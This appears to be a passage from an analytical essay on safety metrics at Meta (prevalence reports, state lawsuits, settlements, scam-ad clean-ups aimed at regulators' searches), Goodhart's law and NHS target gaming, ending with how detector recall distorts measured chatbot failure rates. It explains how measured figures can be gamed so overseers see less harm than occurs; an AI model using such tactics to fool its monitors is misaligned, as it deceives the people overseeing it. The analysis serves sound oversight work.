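Tennessee sued Meta in state court in 2023, and the prevalence reports were central to its case. State of Tennessee compares Meta's published figures with the BEEF results and argues that the reports led parents to think Instagram was safe. It quotes an instruction to employees to present prevalence as "the most important measure of a healthy online community", and Bejar's testimony that he believed Zuckerberg and others focused on the metric because it created a distorted picture.

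As Tennessee describes its consumer protection law, a company can break it with a statement or omission that tends to mislead a reasonable consumer, so Meta could break it even with accurate figures. Meta's reply that prevalence and surveys measure different things is not a complete defence, since Tennessee alleges that ordinary readers could not have known this.

Tennessee's explanation of the discrepancy is weaker. It says that most bullying on Instagram doesn't break the rules, and offers the gap between 0.05% and 28.3% as an illustration. As the calculation above shows, a gap that large could arise even if all of the bullying broke the rules. Tennessee also misdescribes the metric. It treats 0.05% of views as 5 in 10,000 pieces of content, and elsewhere defines prevalence as the share of posted content that Meta removes, which is a different quantity. These mistakes tend to support its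 argument that the public could not be expected to understand the figure.

Bejar's testimony about motives is also only his opinion. He knew the executives and had warned them about the gap, so he can speak to what they had been told. It is harder for him to know why they preferred one metric, and there are innocent reasons to prefer prevalence, such as its usefulness for judging enforcement.

### What the courts decided about the metrics

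New Mexico was the first of these states to get a verdict, when a jury found in March 2026 that Meta had broken state law. The verdict does not establish that Meta calculated prevalence wrongly, that the metric is misleading in itself, or that the survey figures are correct.

In May, a judge without a jury heard the second stage of the case, on the changes New Mexico wanted Meta to make. One possibility was a court-appointed monitor. A Meta compliance executive testified that a monitor would only slow down the development of new child safety features (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Safety Monitor Would Create Roadblock, Judge Told*).

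Meanwhile, 29 other states were jointly suing Meta in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Meta asked the judge to decide the case without a trial, and on 29 June 2026 she refused for the deception claims. Her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) mentions prevalence only once in its discussion of those claims. The states alleged that more than a hundred statements were deceptive, including one from 2021 in which Zuckerberg called Meta's reporting on the prevalence of harmful content a "model".

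Meta argued that the remark was an opinion on a matter of public concern, which the First Amendment protects. The states argued that it was commercial speech, meant to reassure customers and improve the brand. Misleading commercial speech has no such protection. The judge found both readings plausible enough to leave the question for trial.

At this stage, a judge asks only whether there is a real dispute about the facts, and has to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the side that wants a trial. The ruling is therefore not a finding that the prevalence reports misled anyone. The judge also noted that neither side had given her a list of the statements at issue, and she expressly declined to decide anything about specific ones. When she discussed whether Meta's statements were false or misleading, her examples were denials that its products are addictive.

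A settlement ended the trial on 26 August 2026, so the federal court never ruled on the reports. Ortutay and Chan (2026) report in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that 47 states settled, including those in the federal case. With a separate agreement for Texas, Meta may pay about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Scientific American reports that $5.3 billion of that depends partly on whether YouTube and TikTok accept similar restrictions.

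Meta agreed mostly to change the design of its apps. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that teenagers will have a two-hour daily limit across Facebook and Instagram, no access between midnight and 6 a.m. and fewer notifications during school hours. Meta will also hide like counts by default and restrict filters that alter people's appearance.

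An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies. EPIC, an American privacy group, says the checks will last five years. JURIST reports that the auditor can question staff and examine relevant company data, systems and records, except legally privileged material. The auditor reports to a committee of state attorneys general and publishes summaries, and the courts can enforce the terms. This is much stronger outside scrutiny than the examination of the prevalence figures that Meta commissioned from Ernst & Young.

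But the auditor's task is to check whether Meta complies with the agreement. An auditor could confirm that the two-hour limit works on every teenager's phone without learning whether fewer teenagers receive sexual messages from strangers. EPIC's list of Meta's new obligations includes neither a user survey nor any change to the prevalence reports. If Meta still runs TRIPS or a similar survey, the auditor might be able to see the results, but none of the listed obligations requires Meta to keep running it.

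The settlement also creates a foundation to study teenagers' well-being online, Scientific American reports, but the article doesn't say what data the foundation will receive. The foundation could run a weekly survey like BEEF and publish the results, and Meta could not cancel it. But to measure how much of the harm falls outside the rules, the foundation would need Meta's help to link the answers to posts and messages.

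In *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026), New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, objects that the settlement omits protections for children that his state had already won at trial.

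## How a target redirects a team's work

The lawsuits against Meta were about what its published metrics led parents to believe. Metrics also affect what a company's own staff do, especially once managers turn one into a *target*, a value that a team has to reach and is rewarded for reaching. If managers looked at only one column of the table in the first section, even an honest team would probably choose whichever of the three steps improved that column.

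Suppose an analyst has two promising projects but can show results on the company's main metric for only one. She picks that one, perhaps because she trusts the metric. Six months later, her manager assigns two new analysts to the same project because it has visible results. After a few years of such decisions, nearly everyone works on harms that the metric covers, although nobody has falsified anything or decided to neglect the rest.

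In this example, the counted harms do fall. A target can also lead to *gaming*, which means improving a metric without a matching reduction in the harm it stands for, whether or not anyone intends to deceive.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, statistical relationships that central banks relied on were breaking down. This was not very surprising after an oil shock and a sharp rise in inflation, but the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the worst breakdowns involved the measures policymakers had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he proposed as a law that a past statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when policymakers start using it for control. The paper is easiest to find in a reprint, *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984). *Goodharts law* (2018)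 reproduces his recollection that he meant the law as a "humorous, throwaway line".

The American social scientist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law at about the same time. He argued that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt" the activity it was supposed to monitor. Campbell's law covers damage to the work itself as well as the loss of information that Goodhart's law describes.

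The later, blunter version of Goodhart's law that people usually quote, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is too strong. A prevalence estimate from a sound sample still measures prevalence after someone sets a target for it, but its connection to harm may weaken. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

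The *regressional* variant needs nothing but chance. Any imperfect metric equals the true value plus some error, so whoever picks the highest scores also picks the luckiest errors. Suppose a safety team tests many product changes whose true effects on prevalence vary around zero, with a standard deviation of 2%, and the tests have a random error of the same size. If both follow a normal distribution, then

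expected true effect = measured effect × σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_e²)

where σ_G is the standard deviation of the true effects and σ_e that of the errors. A change that seems to cut prevalence by 6% will on average have cut it by 3%. A team that launches its best-looking changes and adds up the measured gains will therefore claim twice what it achieved. Manheim and Garrabrant note that no choice of metric avoids this, unless the metric is exact.

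When errors are normally distributed, a higher score still suggests a better change. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are much more common than extreme true effects, this can reverse, so that among the very highest scores, a higher score goes with a lower true value. For example, if a logging fault occasionally hides half of all violating views from a test, the year's best result is more likely to come from that fault than from a breakthrough.

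In the *extremal* variant, a relationship that holds over the normal range fails at the extremes. Between 20% and 90%, a platform with a higher proactive rate probably has better detection. But to get from 97% to 99%, a platform has to find about three times as many violations itself, or act on two-thirds fewer of the posts that users report. The second is much easier, so a rate of 99.9% may mean that the platform ignores user reports.

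In the *causal* variant, the people who rely on a metric break its link to the goal by acting on the metric directly. Suppose a company notices that abuse is lower in weeks with fewer user complaints. It adds three screens to the complaint form, and complaints fall, but abuse doesn't. Rewording the policy, as in step (c) on the invented platform, has the same effect if the old wording was sound.

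The *adversarial* variant involves someone with different goals. Outside the company, spammers learn to write posts that the classifier scores as harmless. Inside it, a reward can produce what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story about colonial India in which the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, a safety team rewarded for its action count could leave a spammer's account open and delete its next 500 posts, which counts as 500 actions, instead of banning the account on the first day, which counts as one.

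Manheim and Garrabrant consider this last variant the closest to Campbell's law. The other three can occur even when everyone on a team wants exactly what the company wants.

### Why weaker rewards can work better

The analyst who honestly reduced the counted harms and left the others alone fits none of these variants. The standard account of her situation is in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), in which two economists tried to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure and reward output. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and writing and speaking well.

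In their model, a worker divides her effort between a task the employer can measure and one it can't. Her pay is a fixed amount plus α times her measured performance. Both tasks are equally tiring, so only her total effort matters to her. She doesn't mind a certain amount of work, so for a fixed wage she will do that much and divide it however the employer asks.

If the employer raises α above zero, the worker earns extra for an hour on the measured task but not for an hour on the other task, so she moves all her effort to the measured task. The employer gets more work in total but none of the unmeasured kind. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the employer does best with α = 0, a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that this holds even if the worker doesn't mind the risk of variable pay.

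The tasks may compete less completely, so that a reward for one reduces the other without eliminating it. If the employer can measure the first task without error, their formula for the best reward simplifies to

α = B_m − B_u × d

An employer deciding how strongly to reward measured work should take the value of a little more of that work and subtract the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If the worker dislikes risk, errors in measurement make the best reward weaker still. The reward should be stronger if the tasks help each other, so that more measured work also increases unmeasured work. This might be true of a classifier for nudity that also helps investigators find people who extort teenagers with nude photographs.

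Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that an employer with two workers can avoid this problem by putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in the other, and offering strong incentives only in the first. A safety team could give a prevalence target to the people who tune its classifiers but not to its investigators.

The model is about pay, but few companies pay analysts per violating view prevented. Promotions and extra staff could have the same effect if they depend on the metric. A more serious limitation is that a fixed wage works only as well as the employer's instructions, so someone still has to know that the unmeasured task matters and roughly how much.

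### Ten analysts and a prevalence target

Suppose a safety team has ten analysts. In half a year, each can prevent either 1,000 harms that count towards prevalence, such as views of violating posts, or 5,000 equally bad harms that don't, such as threatening private messages on a platform that leaves messages out of its sample. The team meets its target with as few analysts as possible and puts the rest on the uncounted harms.

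| Target for counted harms | Analysts needed for it | Counted harms prevented | Uncounted harms prevented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

The last row prevents a fifth as much harm as the first, but a manager who sees only the third column will think it is the best. The total number of harms prevented is 50,000 minus four times the target, so each increase of 1,000 in the target leads to 4,000 more harms. A modest target therefore does less damage than an ambitious one, but a manager who sees the team reach 5,000 comfortably will be tempted to ask for 6,000 next time.

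The result depends on the ratio of five to one. If the uncounted work prevented only 200 harms per analyst, the target of 10,000 would be right. But a company seldom knows the ratio, because nobody counts the second kind of harm.

### Targets in English health care

English hospitals are a good test of these ideas because the government there attached strong rewards and penalties to a few numbers and neighbouring countries didn't. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how, from 2001, the government gave each National Health Service trust a public rating of zero to three stars. A trust is an organisation that runs local hospitals, ambulances or other care. About 50 kinds of target went into the rating, but a few key ones mattered most. Chief executives of trusts with no stars risked losing their jobs, while trusts with three stars were supervised less.

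Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also measured performance, but they did not attach direct rewards and penalties to it or publish star ratings to shame the worst trusts. This makes them a rough comparison group, although the comparison was not randomized and their health services differed in other ways.

The reported improvements were large. Some of the later figures come from a second article, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006).

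| Key target in England | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department | 23% (2002) | 5.3% (April–June 2004) |
| Life-threatening calls an ambulance reached within eight minutes, in the worst trust | Under 40% (year to March 2000) | 71% (year to March 2005) |
| Patients waiting more than 12 months for a planned admission | 67,000 (March 1998) | 24 (March 2005) |

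By March 2003, almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than 12 months for a planned admission, compared with 10% of patients on the waiting list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

Ambulance services in England and Wales had the same target, to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. In Wales, which had no star ratings, performance stayed at about 50% from 2001 to 2004. England had had the target since 1996, but reported performance jumped only after trusts' star ratings began to depend on it. The target alone seems to have achieved little until someone's job depended on meeting it.

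Some of the English improvement was false. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times. Accurate records should show the number of calls declining fairly smoothly as response times get longer, but the altered records had a spike at eight minutes, which suggests that staff had recorded journeys of eight to nine minutes as within the limit. Trusts also applied the term "life-threatening" very differently, to anywhere from fewer than 10% of emergency calls to more than 50%. Similarly, a platform's prevalence depends on how its policy defines a violation.

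Other trusts met the target without altering any records. Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entering. Hospitals also had to admit emergency patients to a bed within 12 hours, and at least one put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. According to surveys by the British Medical Association, hospitals commonly brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring their performance.

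Eye clinics in Bristol are the clearest example of the multitask problem. They had a target for new patients' first appointments but none for follow-ups, so they met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-ups. At least 25 patients are thought to have lost their vision over two years as a result. Another target required family doctors to offer an appointment within two working days, and many practices responded by refusing to book further ahead. In one survey, 30% of patients said their practice wouldn't let them book three or more working days in advance.

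Surveys of emergency patients help show how much of the improvement was real, just as perceived reach can be a check on prevalence. The share of surveyed patients who said they had left the emergency department within four hours rose from 69% to 77% over the two years to 2004/05. Patients' memories of waiting times aren't exact, but waits probably did get shorter. However, the hospitals' own figure for 2004/05 was much higher, at 96%.

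Bevan and Hood report evidence of gaming at between 7% and 33% of the organisations in the studies they cite. These percentages are not an estimate for the whole health service, because the studies looked for different things and nobody audited the data systematically. Spot checks of waiting lists at 55 trusts found errors, but the auditors concluded that the national trends were still reliable, so it is hard to dismiss the fall from 67,000 to 24 as an invention. It is much less clear what happened to care that had no target. One study found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its critical care for adults.

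Bevan had worked on developing the star ratings, so he writes about their failures as an insider. He and Hood attribute part of the problem to a gradual change in behaviour, as some managers who report honestly see others get better ratings by gaming and learn to do the same.

### Evidence from Meta

There is no comparable study of a social platform. The public evidence is mostly testimony and leaked documents, and most of it concerns Meta.

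According to Bejar, metrics at Meta influence how many people work in a department and come with "concrete incentives" for employees to improve them. Bejar, who for six years reviewed his teams' work with Facebook's top executives every six months, told the Senate that for Meta, "a problem that is not measured is a problem that doesn't exist". His testimony describes a general pattern but gives no example of a team that lost staff because of its numbers.

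According to Bejar, by 2015 his team had built a tool for teenagers who were being bullied. It asked them what had happened and how they felt, then suggested what to do. At first, 11% of users aged 13 to 14 completed the steps. After the team rewrote the steps in language it had tested with teenagers, 82% did. When Bejar returned in 2019, the tool was gone, and his new colleagues had never heard of the research behind it.

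The multitask model would predict this for work that comforts a user without removing a violating post. But Bejar doesn't say why the company dropped the tool, and a redesign or the departure of the people who maintained it might explain the loss just as well.

The Wall Street Journal reported on a former Meta security expert's warnings in November 2023. Carter (2023), in *Former Meta security expert details how executives ignored warnings*, quotes the newspaper's description of prevalence as the "metric of choice" by which narrow rules made Meta's child-safety statistics look good. For example, the rules didn't clearly forbid adults from filling the comments under a teenager's posts with kiss emojis. The metric therefore missed behaviour that most parents would object to, though this doesn't show that anyone at Meta kept the rules narrow to protect the number.

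The most concrete evidence concerns fraud. In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal Meta documents about ads for scams and banned goods, which the technology newsletter Platformer summarized in *Meta has a scam problem*. According to a document from February 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue in the first half of that year, or about $135 million out of $90 billion.

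This number limited how much revenue the team could sacrifice to reduce harm, so it differs from a target for harm itself. The documents also put Meta's revenue from high-risk advertisements at $3.5 billion every six months. If blocking an advertisement costs the company what the advertiser would have paid, the team could have blocked advertisements worth about 4% of that revenue before reaching the limit. Such a limit gives a team a reason to look for measures that cost little revenue, even if more expensive ones would stop more fraud.

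One measure Meta adopted fits this description. Facebook advertisers compete for space in auctions, and Meta began charging suspected scammers more to win them. The company says reports of scams fell in its tests, so the idea may be good. Platformer's summary doesn't connect the measure to the revenue limit.

Meta replied that 0.15% was not a hard limit. It also said that the leaked documents gave "a selective view" because they focused on its efforts to assess the problem and left out much of what it had done to address it. That is a fair warning, since leakers choose which documents to release. However, Meta's first answer disputes only how strict the figure was. To find out how much the limit mattered, an outsider would need to know how often the team asked to exceed it and what its managers said.

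Together, the testimony and documents make it likely that metrics influence staffing and priorities at Meta, and nearly certain that a revenue figure played some part in decisions about scams. They can't show how much harm resulted. Measuring that would require something like the comparison between England and Wales, in which similar teams work with and without a target, and a measure of harm that neither team was trying to improve.

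### The case for targets

The revenue limit also shows why a safety team might want a target of its own. Everyone in a company understands figures for revenue and user growth. A safety team that can't say what its work achieves has to compete for engineers with teams that can point to those figures.

The multitask model also applies to the competition between safety and growth. An engineer who gets promoted for growth but gets nothing for safety will neglect safety, for the same reason that an analyst with a prevalence target neglects private messages. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by weakening the rewards for competing tasks. A company that drops its safety targets but keeps its growth targets does neither. Their argument for weak incentives therefore supports removing a safety target only if the company also weakens its growth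 targets.

Some of the strongest critics of particular targets still want targets. Bejar told the Senate that setting measurable goals and holding people accountable for them works, and that public accountability works even better. He objects to Meta's choice of metric. Bevan and Hood write that nobody would want to go back to the English health service as it was before the targets. In Wales, the auditor general criticized the government for giving hospitals neither strong incentives nor penalties to reduce waiting times.

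In the ten-analyst example, the team prevents 10,000 harms with a target of 10,000. Without a target, it would prevent 50,000 but have nothing to show when the company decides how many analysts it needs. If the company moved eight of the ten to growth teams, the remaining two would prevent 10,000 harms, the same as all ten with the target. The target of 10,000 is therefore better than no target only if the team would otherwise lose more than eight people. A target of 5,000, which lets the team prevent 30,000 harms, is better than no target if the team would otherwise lose more than four. Bejar's testimony and the leaked documents don't show how many people a real team would lose without a target.

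## Cleaning up only what outside inspectors can see

A target can also come from outside the company. For example, a regulator might threaten stricter rules unless it finds fewer scam advertisements. Because the regulator does the counting, the company can't improve the result by changing its own labels or policies. But if the company knows where the regulator will look, it can remove scam advertisements there first.

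Suppose 1,000 scam advertisements are running on a platform, and an inspector's usual searches reach 120 of them.

| What the company deletes | Scams the inspector finds | Fall in the inspector's count | Scams still running | True fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 | – | 1,000 | – |
| 120 at random | about 106 | 12% | 880 | 12% |
| 500 at random | about 60 | 50% | 500 | 50% |
| The 120 that the inspector can find | 0 | 100% | 880 | 12% |

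A company that deletes 500 scams at random does more than four times as much good as one that deletes the right 120, but gets half the credit. In general,

true fall = k × v + (1 − k) × h

where k is the share of scams that the inspector's searches reach, v is the fall among those scams and h is the fall among the rest. The inspector sees only v. That is a fair estimate of the true fall if the company treats both groups alike, as it must when it can't tell them apart. The smaller k is, the cheaper a perfect result becomes. If the searches reached only 1% of the scams, the company could get one by deleting ten advertisements.

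### Japan and Meta's Ad Library

In December 2025, Reuters used internal Meta documents to describe a real case, in an article that Interaksyon reprinted as *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026). In 2024, Japanese regulators were upset about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, many of which promoted fraudulent investments or used fake celebrity endorsements. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. It estimated that doing this worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue.

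The regulators were checking Meta's progress in its Ad Library, a public, keyword-searchable database of ads on its platforms. Meta's staff realized that these searches served as a "simple test" of the company's work against scams. They identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users of the library searched for most when looking for scams. Then they ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted whatever looked fraudulent, both from the library and the platforms. They called this managing the "prevalence perception" of scams, and wanted problematic content to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

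Within a few months, the staff recorded fewer than 100 scam advertisements in a week of searching and none in the last four days. A prominent member of the governing party told a local news outlet that fraudulent advertisements were already decreasing, and the staff cited the interview in a memo. Japan did not impose the verification rule, though the clean-up may not have been the reason. Meta also ran a broader enforcement drive at the time, and the Japanese ministry declined to comment.

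Meta then added the method to what its staff called a "general global playbook" for delaying verification rules, which it has used in the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand. For each country, staff compiled a long list of keywords they thought regulators might search for.

Meta also changed the library so that searches now show only active advertisements by default, which leaves out scams that Meta has already blocked. That is reasonable for someone who wants to see what is running today, but an inspector counting last month's scams would miss many of them. Meta's systems also recheck every advertisement that turns up in a new search. This catches scams that got past the first check, but the inspector's own searches then affect which advertisements Meta checks twice.

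### Meta's reply and the fall in user reports

Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the deletions were not misleading, because Meta removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. He added that fewer scams in the library meant fewer on the platforms, and that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year.

Nobody could lose money to a scam advertisement after Meta deleted it, and the deletions may have prevented more harm than their number suggests if regulators searched for the celebrities whose faces scammers used most. But regulators could no longer use the library to judge how many scams remained, because Meta's staff had removed the results they were likely to see. Four days without finding a scam showed that the staff had been thorough with their list of keywords, but would have been poor evidence that Japan had no scam advertisements left.

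The fall in user reports is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on what anyone typed into the library. But the number of reports depends on two things:

reports = scams that users see × share of those that users report

If users see 100 million scams a week and report 0.1% of them, the company receives 100,000 reports. Reports would fall by half if users saw half as many scams, or if they saw just as many but reported 0.05%.

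Users might report less because nothing happens when they do. According to the Reuters articles collected in Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them. Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports, and its staff hoped to reduce that to 75%. Platformer doubts that a fall in reports is worth celebrating under these conditions. However, it omits that the 100,000 was a weekly figure and writes of tens of thousands of unanswered reports a year. At the weekly rate, there would have been about five million.

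The 96% figure doesn't refute Meta's claim, though, because it concerns messages rather than advertisements and predates the drop in reports. If Meta had always ignored most reports, that would explain a sudden drop only if users lost patience during the past year in particular. Reports could also have fallen because scams became harder to recognize as AI-generated endorsements improved, or because Meta changed something that reduced complaints, as Facebook did for hate speech around 2019. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) announced a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram lacked simple ways to report illegal content.

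Meta could settle the question with its own data by randomly sampling advertisements to find scams and calculating how many reports those scams received per million views in each year. If that rate stayed the same while total reports halved, users were seeing about half as many scams, or at least about half as many of the kind they recognize.

User reports are also more useful in a randomized experiment. If Meta assigned users at random when it tested higher prices for suspected scammers, both groups should have been equally willing to report scams, so the drop in reports that Meta described would be decent evidence that the test group saw fewer of them.

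### Verification in Taiwan and scams elsewhere

Deleting advertisements that an inspector can find at least removes them everywhere. A stricter rule in one country can instead push them into others.

Taiwan passed a law in 2023 requiring platforms to verify financial advertisers, and extended the requirement to all advertisers in 2024. Meta's staff understood that each unverified scam advertisement could bring a $180,000 fine. Meta complied after they calculated that the fines for ignoring the rule would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan.

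In Meta's own tests, verification immediately cut scam advertisements by up to 29% in places that required it, such as Taiwan and Singapore. Taiwan's digital ministry reports much larger falls in two kinds of scam over a year, 96% for investment scams and 94% for impersonation. But Taiwan had also introduced an AI system to scan Meta's advertisements and a website where citizens could report them, so the larger falls can't be attributed to verification alone.

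Many scammers pay to advertise in several countries at once. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its software showed the same advertisements more often in the other countries where the advertiser was running them. A Meta document from March 2025 said that the revenue had been "redistributed/rerouted" and that the harm would be too.

Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz found the same gap when he tested Meta's screening in November 2025. He bought advertisements that offered an absurd 10% weekly return on investments. Meta's system blocked him from targeting Taiwan or Singapore, but it ran the advertisements in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, where more than 20,000 people saw them.

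Reuters gives no figure for how much of the harm moved. Suppose ten countries each have 10 million views of scam advertisements a week. One introduces verification and blocks 29% of its scam views, and 80% of the blocked views reappear in the other nine.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country with verification | 10 million | 7.1 million | −29% |
| Each of the other nine | 10 million | 10.26 million | +2.6% |
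| All ten together | 100 million | 99.4 million | −0.6% |

The first country's regulator would correctly report a large success. The other nine regulators would probably notice nothing, because a rise of 2.6% is easily lost in ordinary variation. Someone would have to add up the results from all ten countries to discover that the rule had prevented only a fifth of what it seemed to prevent. Verification could still work if all ten countries required it, because the blocked advertisements couldn't move to another of them. Meta's staff concluded that verification had to be "enforced globally" to avoid merely moving the harm.

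A company can also focus its efforts on particular countries. In October 2024, Meta's executives presented Mark Zuckerberg with a plan to concentrate on countries where they feared regulators would act soon, instead of cracking down everywhere at once. Stone denied that Meta's policy was to act only when forced. Under such a plan, conditions would improve most in the countries with the most attentive regulators, so figures from those countries would be a poor guide to the rest of the world.

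After that meeting, Meta executives also set an internal goal for the share of the company's worldwide revenue that came from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods. Moving scams between countries would not reduce this share. They estimated it at 10.1% for 2024 and wanted it down to 7.3% a year later. Stone called the 10.1% "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower, but did not provide it.

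### What regulators did in 2026

Japan continued to rely mainly on requests. Its communications ministry (総務省) began monitoring eight large platform companies, including Meta, in November 2025. The ministry's July 2026 assessment, *デジタル広告の流通を巡る諸課題への対応に関するモニタリング（令和７年度）総括* (2026), lists identity checks on advertisers first among the matters needing continued attention. In August, five Japanese authorities cited growing losses and jointly asked Meta, Google, X, TikTok and LY Corporation to strengthen these checks and remove fraudulent advertisements promptly, according to MLex's *Japan asks Google, Meta, TikTok, others to tighten anti-fraud measures* (2026). This was two years after the Ad Library searches had begun to find nothing.

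In November, the communications minister said the ministry would keep encouraging voluntary improvement. 日本時事新聞's report on his remarks, *なりすまし詐欺広告、総務相「自主的な改善を促す」 大手4社は削除実績の開示が不十分* (2026), adds that four large companies disclose too little about their removals.

Evidence of enforcement also helped Meta in court. Yusaku Maezawa, a Japanese entrepreneur, lost a lawsuit against the company over scam advertisements that used his name. 日本ファクトチェックセンター's *SNS上で広がる詐欺、自衛しかない？* (2026) reports that the court found Meta had merely provided a platform, and took into account that it reviews advertisements and suspends some of them.

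The European Union went further on 3 December 2026, when the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission said that millions of these advertisements had generated billions of views in the EU, and that Meta had not given users adequate tools to report them. It wants Meta to find out who is behind its advertisements, for instance through verification. If it confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be more than $12 billion on 2025 revenue.

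Meta rejected the finding and said it had taken down 159 million advertisements and 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Both sides' figures can be true, because the Commission was describing what people saw and Meta what it removed. Besides a public search tool, the Commission used complaints from national regulators, outside evidence and Meta's answers to its requests for information. But if only the EU requires verification, some of the blocked advertisements may run more often outside it.

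### How an inspector could check

An inspector with the power to demand data should ask for a random sample from the log of all advertisement views, and should choose the dates only after they have passed. As long as the log keeps past views, the company can't remove them by deleting the advertisement later. Even a random sample of advertisements, rather than views, would have exposed the trick in the first example. If the 1,000 scams were among 100,000 advertisements, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 100 scams before the clean-up and 88 after it. The drop of 12 is well within the margin of error of about 27, so the inspector would have no reason to announce an improvement.

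An inspector who has only the public library could compare the results for familiar search terms with the results for new ones. If scams almost vanish under the familiar terms but remain common under the new ones, Meta has probably cleaned up selectively. Each new term works only for a short time, because the company can see what people search for.

The inspector also needs its own definition of a scam. When Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, Meta's staff found that only 23% broke Meta's rules. The other 77% included promotions for fake concert tickets and job advertisements from people posing as major technology companies.

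Checks have to continue after the figures improve. In the second half of 2024, a special team at Meta cut ads for scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% of the company's advertising revenue from China. An inspector who visited only at the end of that year would have reported that the problem had halved. Meta then disbanded the team, which Stone said was always meant to be temporary, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%.

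Scams can move to other countries, to other accounts or out of advertising altogether. Meta estimated in December 2024 that its users encountered 15 billion high-risk scam advertisements a day and another 22 billion scam attempts in places like private messages, dating profiles and free classified listings. An inspector who checks only paid advertisements would count a scammer's switch to messages as a success.

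Records of stolen money can expose some of these moves, because deleting an advertisement after the victim has paid doesn't remove the loss from the record. A British regulator linked 54% of the money lost to payment scams in 2023 to Meta's products. In Japan, cases of investment fraud on social media fell to 483 in September 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *なりすまし詐欺広告、総務省が大手5社から聞き取り SNS投資詐欺は9月483件まで減少* (2026). Such figures arrive late and leave out victims who never come forward, and a one-month drop proves little.

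## What AI companies measure in deployed chatbots and agents

On a social platform, other people write the scams and insults. A chatbot's words come from the company's own system, in answer to something a user typed. A user who mentions suicide has broken no rule and may be asking for help, so it would make little sense to count the message as a violation. Whether the conversation does harm depends largely on how the model responds, so the number of failures has two factors:

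bad responses = risky conversations × share of them in which the model responds badly

A company has much less control over the first factor. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* cites an estimate that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year. Some of them will bring it up with a chatbot. If more people do so because they trust the chatbot, risky conversations increase even though nothing has gone wrong. A chatbot that changed the subject whenever someone seemed upset might reduce these conversations, because users would learn not to mention their troubles.

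The factors also affect each other. A chatbot that agrees with a user's delusion on Monday may cause several more risky conversations by Friday.

### How a weaker detector improves the figures

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 risky conversations a week in *production traffic*, meaning use by real users, and responds badly in 5% of them, or 50,000. Nobody can read every conversation, so the company runs a detector to flag the risky ones and a grader to check how the model responded in each flagged conversation. Assume the grader makes no mistakes.

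If the detector's recall is 80%, it flags 800,000 of the risky conversations, and the company counts 40,000 failures among them. If a new version's recall is 50%, the company counts 25,000. The count has fallen by more than a third, but 50,000 failures still occur.

Reporting a rate instead of a count solves this only if the conversations the detector misses are like the ones it finds. In the example, 40,000 out of 800,000 and 25,000 out of 500,000 are both 5%. But real detectors probably miss the subtle cases, and a chatbot is likely to handle those badly too, since it also has to detect that something is wrong. Suppose half of the risky conversations are obvious, with bad responses in 2% of them, and half are subtle, with bad responses in 8%. The detector catches all the obvious ones.

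| Detector's recall | Subtle conversations caught | Failures counted | Measured failure rate | Failures that occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 300,000 | 34,000 | 4.25% | 50,000 |
| 50% | 0 | 10,000 | 2% | 50,000 |

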